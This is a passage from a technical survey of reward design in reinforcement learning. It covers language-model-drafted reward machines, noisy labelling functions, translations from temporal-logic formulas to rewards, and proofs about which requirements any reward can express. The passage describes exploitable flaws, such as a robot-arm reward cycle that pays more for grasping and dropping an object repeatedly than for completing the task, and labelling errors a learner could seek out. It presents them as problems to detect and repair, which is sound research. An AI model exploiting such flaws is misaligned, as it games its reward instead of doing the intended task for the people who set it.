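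People intervened in three of the seven groups of tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues list. In one, the reward machine didn't handle an agent dropping its key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards. In the third, a set of robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person changed the reward values.

The final machines are printed in the paper, and checking them by hand reveals further errors. The corrected robot-arm machine still has a cycle that an agent can repeat to gain reward. The agent gets +0.2 for approaching the object, +0.4 for grasping it and −0.4 for dropping it, which returns the machine to its starting state. Each round adds 0.2, so 15 rounds give 3, compared with 2.9 for doing the whole task once. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that none of their machines has a cycle like this.

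In a Minecraft-like game, the agent must collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order. The printed machine attaches the rewards for the last three to transitions that don't exist, so the agent is rewarded only for collecting wood. In a task with two locked doors, the machine finishes when the agent either enters the last room or picks up a ball. If the ball is in that room, the machine finishes before the agent can get the larger reward for picking it up.

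The agents learned most of these tasks anyway. They also received the environment's own reward for success, and the code that ran may have differed from the printed version. The critic model evidently didn't find the cycle or the missing transitions, which a simple program could have found in well under a second. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification as future work.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model drafts a correct reward machine. The model wrote 10 drafts for each of 12 tasks, which were set in a grid world, a robot-arm simulation and a 3D room. A draft counted as correct if it accepted the same shortest sequences of facts as a machine written by an expert, up to a length of 15. The test didn't compare the sizes of the rewards.

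When the model received a list of facts to use, all 120 drafts passed. When it also had to choose the facts, 114 passed, and the other six were malformed, for example because one input matched two transitions. A program can detect that fault without comparing the draft to an expert's machine.

These results depended on asking the model to split each task into independent parts. For "open both the drawer and the window", it wrote one small machine for each part, and a program combined the two into a machine that allows either order. When the model had to write the whole machine at once, it failed all 10 times on this task and on two others that allow several orders. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their agents with the experts' machines, so the agents' success rates don't measure the quality of the drafted machines.

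### When "has coffee" is wrong

All these checks assume that the labelling function is correct. If it outputs "coffee" when the robot has an empty cup, even a correct machine gives the full reward for delivering that empty cup. A single error is enough, because the machine stays in *carrying* afterwards. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false "coffee" label, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. Errors that always occur in the same place are worse, because a learner can find that place and learn to go there.

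Language models also write labelling functions as code. In ARM-FM's task with two doors, one such function had to detect whether the agent had entered the last room. The function printed in the paper tests whether the agent is in the five leftmost columns of the grid, which a code comment describes as an "example check". The function would be wrong in any layout where the last room is somewhere else.

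In RM-VLM, a vision-language model answers a question about each fact from camera images. Its accuracy varied widely:

| Fact | Images in which it is true | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a red object (grid world) | 5.5% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Cube in the drawer | 17% | 99% | 83% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% | 68% |
| Window fully open | 36% | 59% | 64% |

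The model's labels for the window were worse than guesses made without looking at the images. On a task that requires closing the drawer and the window and then locking both, agents trained with the model's labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for agents trained with correct labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the model's labels, so the effect of labeling errors also depends on the algorithm.

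Parac, Ardon and colleagues reduced the damage by replacing the machine's single current state with a probability for each state. In their example, the task is to reach a red object in a grid world where every object has both a colour and a shape. If the image model detects "red" but no shape, the detection is probably a mistake, and the probability that the agent is still at the start of the task is 94%. If the model detects "red" and "circle" together, the probability that the agent has finished is 84%. The reward depends on these probabilities, so one false detection doesn't earn the full amount.

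They tested this by flipping correct labels at random. The task was to visit six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green.

| Labels flipped | Episodes in which the machine's state became wrong | Success when trusting every label | Success with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

(The second column is for agents that trusted every label.)

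The method needs an estimate of how often each label is wrong, which requires some correctly labelled examples. At a flip rate of 5%, assuming half the true error rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero. Random flips are also an easier test than systematic errors, such as the errors for the window.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of inferring a reward machine from noisy recordings. Agents using the inferred machines did about as well as agents using handwritten ones. The paper calls a machine valid for a recording if it ends in the accepting state when the task succeeded, in the rejecting state when the task failed for good, and in neither when the task was unfinished. A reviewer can apply the same test to a handwritten machine and its labelling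 function before training, using a few recordings whose outcomes are known.

The choice of recordings matters when the labelling function is a trained model. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train one on correctly labelled recordings, then use its output for all further training. They call the result a surrogate task, which matches the intended task only as far as the learned labels are correct. Recordings of ordinary behaviour can miss labelling errors that an agent would encounter during training, just as a list of ordinary trajectories can miss a flaw in a reward.

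## Turning "infinitely often" into a reward

The coffee task ends with a delivery, but some requirements never end. For example, a robot that serves an office all year should keep delivering coffee. Designers can write such requirements in linear temporal logic and have a program translate the formula into a reward. One proof about the translation can then cover every formula and every environment of a given kind, so designers don't have to check each reward separately. The proof doesn't establish whether a formula captures what its author meant.

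### From formula to reward

LTL formulas describe endless sequences of steps. They combine named facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F delivery | At some step, there is a delivery | Deliver the coffee eventually |
| G ¬decoration | At every step, the robot is off the decorations | Never step on a decoration |
| ¬office U coffee | The robot stays out of the office until it has coffee, and it does get coffee | Fetch the coffee first |
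| G F delivery | At every step, another delivery still lies ahead | Deliver infinitely often |
| F G charger | From some step on, the robot is always at the charger | Settle at the charger for good |

The usual translation has four steps:

1. A program turns the formula into an automaton that reads the named facts, as a reward machine does. The automaton has no final state, because the run never ends. Instead, some of its transitions count as accepting, and a run meets the formula if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Automata with this rule are called Büchi automata.
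2. The designer pairs the automaton's state with the environment's state. The result is the "product".
3. Accepting transitions earn a reward.
4. A standard learning algorithm maximises the reward.

For G F delivery, the automaton needs only one state. It has an accepting transition for steps with a delivery and an ordinary one for all other steps.

Under the requirement, the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. It is hard to design a reward that always makes such a policy optimal, because the formula depends only on whether accepting steps continue forever, while a reward also depends on how often they occur. For example, a policy that is certain to deliver every ten steps is better under the formula than one that has a 50% chance of delivering at every step and a 50% chance of never delivering. But if each delivery earns 1, the unreliable policy earns five times as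 much on average.

### A translation with two counterexamples

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues proposed an early translation of this kind in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They used Rabin automata because deterministic Büchi automata can't express some formulas, such as F G charger. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, one good and one bad. A run meets the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

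The translation makes a separate reward function for each pair, with a positive reward in good states, a negative one in bad states and 0 elsewhere. The designer trains one policy per pair and then checks which of them meets the formula. Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if some policy meets the formula with certainty, then maximising the reward for at least one pair yields such a policy, provided the discount factor is high enough and the penalty large enough. They also conjectured that when certainty is impossible, the method finds the policy with the highest probability of success.

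They tested it on a robot in a 5 × 5 grid, which had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third, and on the traffic lights at two intersections. The robot learned a policy that met its formula, and the learned traffic controller often met its formula too. But *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed with two small examples that the theorem is false.

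One example uses a 2 × 2 grid. In everyday terms, the robot starts in one corner, with charger A in the same row, charger B in the same column and a stairwell diagonally opposite. It must settle at either charger for good and never enter the stairwell:

(F G A ∨ F G B) ∧ G ¬stairwell

The robot can rest or go. "Go" takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. If the robot goes once and then rests, it is certain to satisfy the formula, because both cells it can reach have chargers.

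The Rabin automaton has one pair for each charger. Under the reward for A, a robot at B earns nothing by resting, so the best policy sets off again. From B, it enters the stairwell with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Let x be the probability of ending up at A from the start. Then

x = p + (1 − p)·(1 − p)·x

so x = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p).

Under the reward for B, the same reasoning gives y = (1 − p) + p·p·y, so y = 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both probabilities are 2/3, so the robot ends up in the stairwell in one run out of three with either reward.

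The mistake is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues stated without proof. They claimed that a policy meets the formula with certainty only if a single pair works wherever the policy ends up, but here each charger needs its own pair. Both case studies had automata with one pair, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

The other counterexample uses only one pair. The robot must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue cell. One action is certain to satisfy the formula and another is risky, but the reward favours the risky action whenever its probability of success, p, exceeds 1/2.

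This threshold arises, for example, if the safe action leads to a loop in which every second cell is green, which gives an average reward of 1/2 per step. With probability p, the risky action takes the robot to a green cell where it can stay, and otherwise to the blue cell. The robot then earns either 1 or 0 per step, so the expected average is p. With p = 0.9, the risky action earns 0.9 per step and the safe action 0.5, although the risky action breaks the requirement in one run out of ten.

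The proof doesn't account for this because it compares the two policies from the blue cell, where the worse one gets stuck. The safe policy would do no better from that cell, but it never enters it.

A penalty for each step after entering the blue cell could help, but it would have to exceed (p − 0.5)/(1 − p), which is 4 for p = 0.9 and 49 for p = 0.99, so the designer would need to know p. A penalty also wouldn't help if the robot gets stuck in a room without green cells. The automaton can't distinguish being stuck from a long wait, so it has no bad state to penalise.

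Rabin automata can still work with a different reward. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) combines all the pairs in one learning problem by adding a pair's index to the state. The method's guarantee holds only for discount factors above some threshold.

### A small chance of stopping at each accepting step

Hahn and colleagues repaired the translation by changing both the automaton and the reward. They used a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has an initial part with no accepting transitions and a final part where each input leads to at most one next state. The learner decides when to jump from the initial part to the final part, as if jumping were an extra action.

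In the charger example, the robot can go once, see which charger it has reached, and then jump to that charger's part of the automaton. From then on, every step at the charger is accepting, and leaving it makes success impossible. The designer no longer has to choose a charger before training.

The new reward removes the advantage of frequent accepting steps. At each one, the run moves to an added sink state with probability 1 − ζ (zeta), and otherwise continues as usual. The sink earns 1 per step forever, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is therefore the probability of reaching the sink. If K is the number of accepting steps that a policy would make in an endless run without the sink, its value is the average of

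1 − ζᴷ

If K is infinite, the run is certain to reach the sink, however far apart its accepting steps are. In the example with green and blue cells, the safe action now has a value of 1 and the risky action a value of p, so the safe action is better for every p below 1.

If K is finite, the run still has some chance of reaching the sink, so a policy can earn reward without meeting the formula. The proof shows that this error becomes harmless when ζ is close enough to 1:

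1. Let a be the probability that a policy meets the formula. Every run that meets it reaches the sink, so the policy's value is at least a.
2. A run that makes only k accepting steps reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). The policy's value is therefore at most a + (1 − ζ)f, where f is the average number of accepting steps before the policy settles into a set of states that it never leaves.
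3. It is enough to consider policies that choose their actions from the current state of the product, and there are finitely many of these. So there is a gap δ between the highest probability of success and the next highest.
4. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than δ for every policy, no inferior policy can have the highest value.

If some policy meets the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only such policies have a value of 1. Otherwise, the designer needs a ζ above a threshold that depends on f and δ, which depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

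For example, suppose the robot can use one of two coffee machines. The old one works now, but breaks for good with probability q after each delivery, so it is certain to break eventually. The new one has a 50% chance of working forever and a 50% chance of never starting. By the formula G F delivery, the new machine is better, with a success probability of 0.5 against 0. Its value under the reward is also 0.5, but the old machine's value is

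(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ + ζq)

With ζ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, this is 0.91, so the robot chooses the old machine. It would choose the new machine only if ζ exceeded 1/(1 + q), which is about 0.999. For a machine that breaks once in 100,000 deliveries, ζ would have to exceed 0.99999. Without a lower limit on q, no value of ζ guarantees that the robot will choose the new machine. Alur and colleagues report that in practice, people use a large default value.

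### The cost of a large ζ

A value of ζ very close to 1 makes learning slow, because the learner receives a reward only at the sink, which it reaches after 1/(1 − ζ) accepting steps on average. With ζ = 0.9999, that is 10,000 accepting steps.

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reduces the delay by giving a reward of 1 at every accepting step and keeping the same chance of stopping. This multiplies every policy's value by 1/(1 − ζ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The learner can also do without the sink and discount only when it earns a reward, so that successive accepting steps earn 1, ζ, ζ² and so on. Unlike ordinary discounting, this doesn't penalise waiting, so a clean 20-step route to the office is worth as much as a clean 6-step one. The threshold for ζ still applies.

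Too small a ζ can also mislead a learner when the theorem allows any value. In one of the 2018 experiments, one path had many accepting steps but led to a dead end. Another had no accepting steps at first but reached a place where they continued forever. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps with a low ζ, the learner rated both paths about equally and chose between them at random, which gave it a 50% chance of success. With a higher ζ, it reliably chose the correct path.

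Another difficulty is reading a policy off the learned values. If the robot can deliver now or wait, both actions have a value of 1, because it can still deliver later. But a robot that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers. Hahn and colleagues' software chooses at random among tied actions. A model checker confirmed the success probabilities that the learner found on 21 test problems, including both counterexamples and the two case studies from 2014.

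### Which translations are possible

The sink changes the environment. Without such a change, no discounted reward is optimality-preserving for all transition probabilities, even when the formula is only "eventually b", where b is any named fact. Alur and colleagues prove this, including for reward machines and rewards that depend on the whole history.

For example, suppose a robot can take a fast lift or a slow one. The fast lift arrives after one step with probability 0.99 and otherwise traps the robot forever. The slow lift has a 0.1% chance of arriving at each step, so it is certain to arrive eventually. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the fast lift is worth 0.98 and the slow lift 0.09. The slow lift is worth more only if γ is above about 0.99999, and a slower lift would need a higher γ.

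The general proof applies the same idea to any proposed reward and discount factor. If the slow lift never arrived, the fast lift would need to have the higher return by some margin. Suppose the slow lift instead has a tiny chance of arriving at each step. It is then certain to arrive eventually, but so late that discounting makes its success almost worthless. Suppose also that the fast lift has a tiny chance of failing. If both chances are small enough, the fast lift still has the higher return, even though it is now the worse choice.

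The limit-average reward, the average reward per step over an endless run, avoids this problem. For "eventually b", a reward machine can give 0 per step until b happens and 1 per step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if b ever happens and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value equals its probability of success. For "never b", the machine gives 1 per step until b happens and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues show that these translations preserve optimality for all transition probabilities.

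They also prove that this approach fails for "infinitely often b" if the machine reads only named facts and must work in every environment. Any such machine must give a higher average reward when b is always true than when b is never true. But b can happen infinitely often and still be so rare that the average is almost the same as if it never happened. A gamble with a high chance of making b true at every step then earns more than a policy that makes b true rarely but infinitely often. The green and blue cells show this conflict for one reward, while the theorem covers every finite machine of this type.

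### A machine built for one environment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward machine could work for all LTL formulas if the designer tailored it to the environment's states and actions without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that it can.

The machine needs memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average reward as a car that visits it once and then drives the same way. A machine that counts the visits as zero, one, or more than one can give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise.

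The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A program searches the product for regions where the system can stay forever and meet the formula by following one fixed action in each state. The machine gives 1 for every step in such a region, but 0 from then on if the system deviates from the fixed actions. The reward no longer depends on how often b happens, so a robot that follows a fixed 100-step delivery loop earns the same 1 per step as one that delivers at every step.

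If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records the ones that occur and works out the regions from this list. At first it may make mistakes, such as rewarding the robot for staying in a loop before it has recorded that one of the actions can lead out. If the robot keeps using the loop, the machine will almost certainly record this exit eventually. The earlier rewards then don't matter, because a finite number of steps has no effect on a long-run average.

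The proof shows that a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula. It also shows that for any given policy, there is a policy with an average reward at least as high as the given policy's probability of satisfying it. The optimal average reward therefore equals the optimal probability, and a policy within 0.01 of the optimal average reward is also within 0.01 of the optimal probability.

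To get this guarantee, though, the learner has to treat each form of the record as a different state. With 100 possible transitions, the record can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, the machine is only about as large as the automaton for the formula.

The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1. It eventually finds an optimal policy, but nobody can say after how many steps. Alur and colleagues had already proved that for "never b", no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples fixed in advance. A perfectly safe route and one that fails once in a billion steps look the same in any short trial, but the second is certain to fail over an endless run.

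### Learning without restarts

Most of these methods return the system to a starting state from time to time during training. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation for systems that learn in a single uninterrupted run, and proves that learning converges under two restrictions.

One condition is that the system can get from any state to any other. (A weaker version also allows some states that the system eventually leaves for good.) This rules out dead ends such as the blue cell or a broken lift, so "infinitely often b" becomes much easier to turn into a reward. If b is reachable, it is always reachable again, and a policy that stops producing b earns less than it could.

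Adding an automaton to the environment can create new dead ends, because the automaton may enter a state it can't leave. Kazemi and colleagues construct their reward machines so that this doesn't happen. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without restarts, even where earlier methods failed. It can also maximise an ordinary reward, such as low energy use, among the policies that meet the formula.

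The other restriction is that the system must be unable to violate the formula in a finite time. "Infinitely often b" and "eventually always b" qualify, but "never step on a decoration" doesn't. Any formula φ can be put into the required form by writing F φ instead, but this can change its meaning. For example, G ¬decoration becomes F G ¬decoration, or "from some point on, never step on a decoration". A robot that steps on decorations throughout its first week and never again satisfies the new formula, so even a correct translation to a reward would start from a weaker requirement than the original.

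### Scoring how strongly a formula holds

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a learner gets no credit for coming close. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and can score how strongly a formula holds. The score, called robustness, is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. For "distance > 0.5", the score is the distance minus 0.5. The score for "and" is the lower of the two parts' scores, and the score for "always" is the lowest over time. The score for "or" is the higher of the two, and the score for "eventually" is the highest over time.

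Suppose a car should always stay more than 0.5 metres from the walls. One drive keeps 2 metres away except for a single moment at 0.6 metres, so it scores 0.1. Another stays at 0.65 metres throughout and scores higher, at 0.15, although it is much closer to the wall almost all the time.

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on a single moment among the weaknesses of robustness as a reward. Another is that when a formula joins several requirements with "and", the one with the lowest score masks the rest, so improving the others does not raise the reward. The score also applies to a whole trajectory rather than a single step, so a learner may have to wait until the end of the episode for its reward, with no indication of which action produced it. Scoring shorter stretches of the trajectory only partly solves this.

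If nothing happens by chance and some trajectory has a positive robustness score, the trajectory with the highest score meets the formula. When chance is involved, maximising the average score can favour a policy that fails more often. For example, a policy that always scores 0.1 meets the formula every time, but its average is lower than the 0.4 of a policy that scores 0.5 in nine runs out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth, when it hits the wall. Giving 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise would rank the two policies correctly, but the learner would again get no credit for coming close.

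### Ranking safety above the goal and the goal above comfort

Berducci and colleagues built hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) to avoid these weaknesses. The designer writes requirements and sorts them into safety, target and comfort. In their driving example, the safety requirement is never to hit a wall and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements cover lane position, speed limits and smooth control.

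A basic reward pays only for reaching the target, and a safety violation ends the episode. HPRS adds potential-based shaping, the kind of hint whose total cancels over an episode. Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1 in the current state, and the potential is a weighted sum of these scores. The weight of a requirement is the product of the scores of all the more important ones:

potential = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of comfort scores)

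When the car is halfway round the track, with a safety score of 1, a target score of 0.5 and comfort scores that add up to 4, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. If the safety score drops to 0, so does the potential. Comfort counts for more as the car nears its target, and the designer doesn't have to tune any weights.

Berducci and colleagues prove that the best policy with shaping is also best under the basic reward, but this doesn't guarantee that it best meets the list of requirements. The basic reward has no term for comfort, so a smooth lap and a jerky lap earn the same. A car that crashes before finishing and a car that never moves both earn 0, even though safety is at the top of the list.

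In experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, HPRS produced more comfortable behaviour than competing methods. The theorem can't explain this, because hints that cancel don't change which policy is best. The improvement may come from how the hints guide training, or from a discount factor in the learning algorithm, which would stop the hints from cancelling exactly.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same shaping only for target and comfort, and makes safety a separate constraint on the policy. The shaping again doesn't change which policies are best, but only policies that satisfy the constraint are now considered, so a car can't make up for too many crashes by finishing more laps.

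## Tasks that no reward function can express

Sometimes safety must be a separate constraint because no reward function can express the requirement. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that such requirements exist even when the designer knows the environment exactly. By contrast, the non-existence results for temporal logic concern rewards that must work for all transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that, before any training, either finds a reward function that expresses a task or shows that none exists.

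Their results cover Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current step, and deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

### Three ways to state a task

Suppose a robot shuttles forever between a kitchen and an office, which are connected by a north corridor and a south corridor. A policy picks one corridor for leaving each room. NS stands for going north from the kitchen and south from the office, and the other policies are NN, SN and SS. The designer can state a task in three ways:

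- **A set of acceptable policies.** "Come back by the other corridor" accepts NS and SN. A reward expresses the set if all acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** The designer says which policies are better than, worse than or as good as others, and may leave some pairs unranked. The values must agree with every stated comparison.
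- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** The designer compares trajectories of a fixed length, and their returns must agree. This suits requirements such as "reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least get halfway within 20".

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser condition for sets, in which acceptable policies can have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For example, "use the north corridor at least once per round trip" makes every policy except SS acceptable. A reward of 1 for going north and 0 for going south meets the looser condition. No reward meets the strict condition, because any reward that gives the three acceptable policies equal values also gives SS that value.

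### Two inequalities that contradict each other

No reward function can express "come back by the other corridor", even under the looser condition. Let k_N and k_S be the rewards for leaving the kitchen by the north and south corridors, and o_N and o_S the rewards for leaving the office. Suppose the agent starts in the kitchen, γ = 0.9, and the first step is undiscounted. The kitchen rewards then have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, and the office rewards have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.9³ + … ≈ 4.74.

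NS must have a higher value than NN:

5.26·k_N + 4.74·o_S > 5.26·k_N + 4.74·o_N, so o_S > o_N

SN must also have a higher value than SS:

5.26·k_S + 4.74·o_N > 5.26·k_S + 4.74·o_S, so o_N > o_S

No reward values satisfy both conditions. Using a different discount factor changes the weights but doesn't remove the contradiction. If the designer makes both NS and SN optimal, NN and SS become optimal too, and training may produce either of those.

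*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a test that a designer can apply by hand. Some reward makes exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the set can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and letting the policy choose freely among them. The corridor task fails this test because the action permitted in the office depends on the choice made in the kitchen. "Always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason.

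Despite the theorem, a robot trained by reward can still meet the requirement. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving +1 for the action it would take and −1 for any other. Doing this for NS produces an optimality-preserving objective, since the only optimal policy meets the requirement. But the designer has to work out the policy first, and the reward may be wrong if the environment changes. If somebody locks the office's south exit, the robot can still meet the requirement with SN, but the reward for NS now makes NN optimal.

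### The linear program

The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard way to maximise a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value, which is therefore linear in the unknown rewards.
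2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no reward does.

The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise doubling them would double ε. For the corridor task, NN and SS form the fringe. The values of NS and SN always add up to the same total as those of NN and SS, so ε can't exceed zero. If only NS is acceptable, the program finds a reward with ε ≈ 9.47.

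Checking the fringe is enough because a designer can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the constraints hold, the optimal policy must be acceptable, since changing an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one this way would mean passing through the fringe, where values are lower. Improving an unacceptable policy until it is optimal must therefore also pass through the fringe. The unacceptable policy's value is no higher than that of the fringe policy reached, so it is lower than the value of every acceptable policy.

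The running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and listed policies. For an ordering with N comparisons, Abel and colleagues estimate a running time of about N³. But the list of policies can be enormous. In an office with 108 cells and four possible moves, a route through 20 cells leaves 88 cells where the robot's choice doesn't matter, so about 10⁵³ policies follow that route. The designer would have to list all of them as acceptable, because no reward can separate policies that differ only in places the robot never visits. Restricting the rewards to a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, makes the problem NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that version.

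The program needs the discount factor, the starting state and the probability of every transition. If the designer is unsure which of several environments is correct, the program can combine their constraints and look for one reward that works in all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't write requirements at random, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often real requirements are inexpressible.

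### Fairness, caution and keeping a way back

Skalse and Abate study three kinds of requirement that people write in practice. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including randomised ones.

**"Share the deliveries fairly between two offices"** is a task with several objectives. Suppose fairness means serving the worse-off office as well as possible, and the robot makes one delivery per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always serving office A gives A a discounted total of 10 deliveries and B none. Tossing a coin for each delivery gives each office 5 on average, so it should rank above serving only A or only B. If the reward is a for each delivery to A and b for each delivery to B, the values are 10a for serving only A, 10b for serving only B and 5a + 5b for tossing a coin. The last value is halfway between the other two, so no choice of a and b makes it higher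 than both.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward can express a combination of several objectives, then a weighted sum of their rewards can too. This rules out nearly all strict priorities, such as "safety first, then speed", and requirements to maximise one thing while keeping another above a minimum.

**Risk aversion.** An example is the requirement "Make money, but don't gamble with it." Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays more on average. One reason is that the second million is worth less to them than the first. If the first is worth 1 and the second 0.5, the total reward for earning both should be 1.5. But a Markov reward can't depend on how much the system has already earned, so if a million earned today gets a reward of 1, another million earned tomorrow also gets 1, for a total of 2 without discounting.

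More generally, if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. The designer therefore can't make the system more cautious by changing the reward function without also changing how it ranks trajectories.

Skalse and Abate call a requirement modal if it depends on what could happen, such as "Always be able to get back to the start." Two buildings might be identical except that in one of them, a door locks behind the robot. Going through the door produces the same trajectory in both, so a reward function gives it the same return, but it violates the requirement only in the building where the door locks. Linear temporal logic can't express this requirement either, because its formulas describe only what does happen.

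The designer can write a suitable reward for any one building by listing the places with no way back and penalising them. Skalse and Abate consider this inadequate because people use reinforcement learning largely for environments they don't know in detail. This objection is weaker for a designer who already has a model of the environment, because a model checker can compute the list.

### Are these requirements unreasonable?

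One could reply that a rational person wouldn't hold preferences that no reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which a reward can express a set of preferences. Abel and Ho (2026) summarise these conditions in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as the four classical axioms of rational choice and a fifth axiom about time.

The corridor requirement breaks only the fifth axiom, because the better way back depends on the way out, which is not an irrational preference. Refusing any risk of a breakage, however small, in exchange for more deliveries breaks the continuity axiom. The coffee requirement doesn't specify whether a breakage is worse than no coffee, so it breaks the axiom that any two options must be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rewards exclude goals of this last kind, and suggests being open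 to other ways of stating goals.

### Which repairs work

The designer can add memory to the state, or use constraints or several rewards instead of one.

| Requirement | Memory in the state | Constraints or several rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Come back by the other corridor | Works | Fails if the robot can randomise |
| Share deliveries fairly | Works for fairness within each run | Works for fairness on average |
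| Make money without gambling | Works | Not in general |
| Never risk a breakage for more deliveries | Fails | Works with an order of priority |
| Break something on at most 1% of trips | Fails | Works |
| Always be able to get back | Fails | Fails |

If the state records which corridor the robot used last, as a reward machine could, the reward can be 1 each time the robot returns by the other corridor. For the money requirement, the state can record the total earned so far, so that the second million earns a reward of 0.5. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for problems with such a running total, which it calls a stock. According to Abel and Ho, these methods also allow goals such as keeping a total within a given range. However, recording a total with 1,000 possible values multiplies the number of states by 1,000.

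Adding memory can change what a requirement means. A robot that counts deliveries could earn a reward whenever the smaller of the two offices' counts rises. If a robot instead tosses a coin on its first day and then serves only the winning office, both offices do equally well on average over many runs, but in every run one of them gets nothing. This robot earns zero under the count-based reward, yet it is perfectly fair when judged by average deliveries. The person who wrote "fairly" has to specify whether it applies to each run or to the average over runs.

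Memory doesn't help with "at most 1% of trips" because a policy's value is an average over trajectories. If breakages lower the return, a breakage rate of 0.5% scores better than 1%, although both meet the requirement. Subramani and colleagues prove that no way of scoring whole trajectories can express this kind of probability threshold.

Constraints can express some tasks that no reward function can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, uses them to solve the two-state task of Abel and colleagues. In the corridor version, the designer requires the discounted count of trips through the south corridor to be between 2 and 8. The totals are 0 for NN, 4.74 for NS, 5.26 for SN and 10 for SS, so only the acceptable policies, NS and SN, satisfy the constraint. Miura proves that constraints can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable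 ones, provided that no two policies differ only in states they never visit.

But a robot that tosses a coin in each room has a total of 5, so it also passes, even though it comes back the way it went half the time. Tighter limits can't exclude it. Its average use of each corridor from each room is exactly halfway between NS's and SN's, so it satisfies every constraint on averages that both satisfy.

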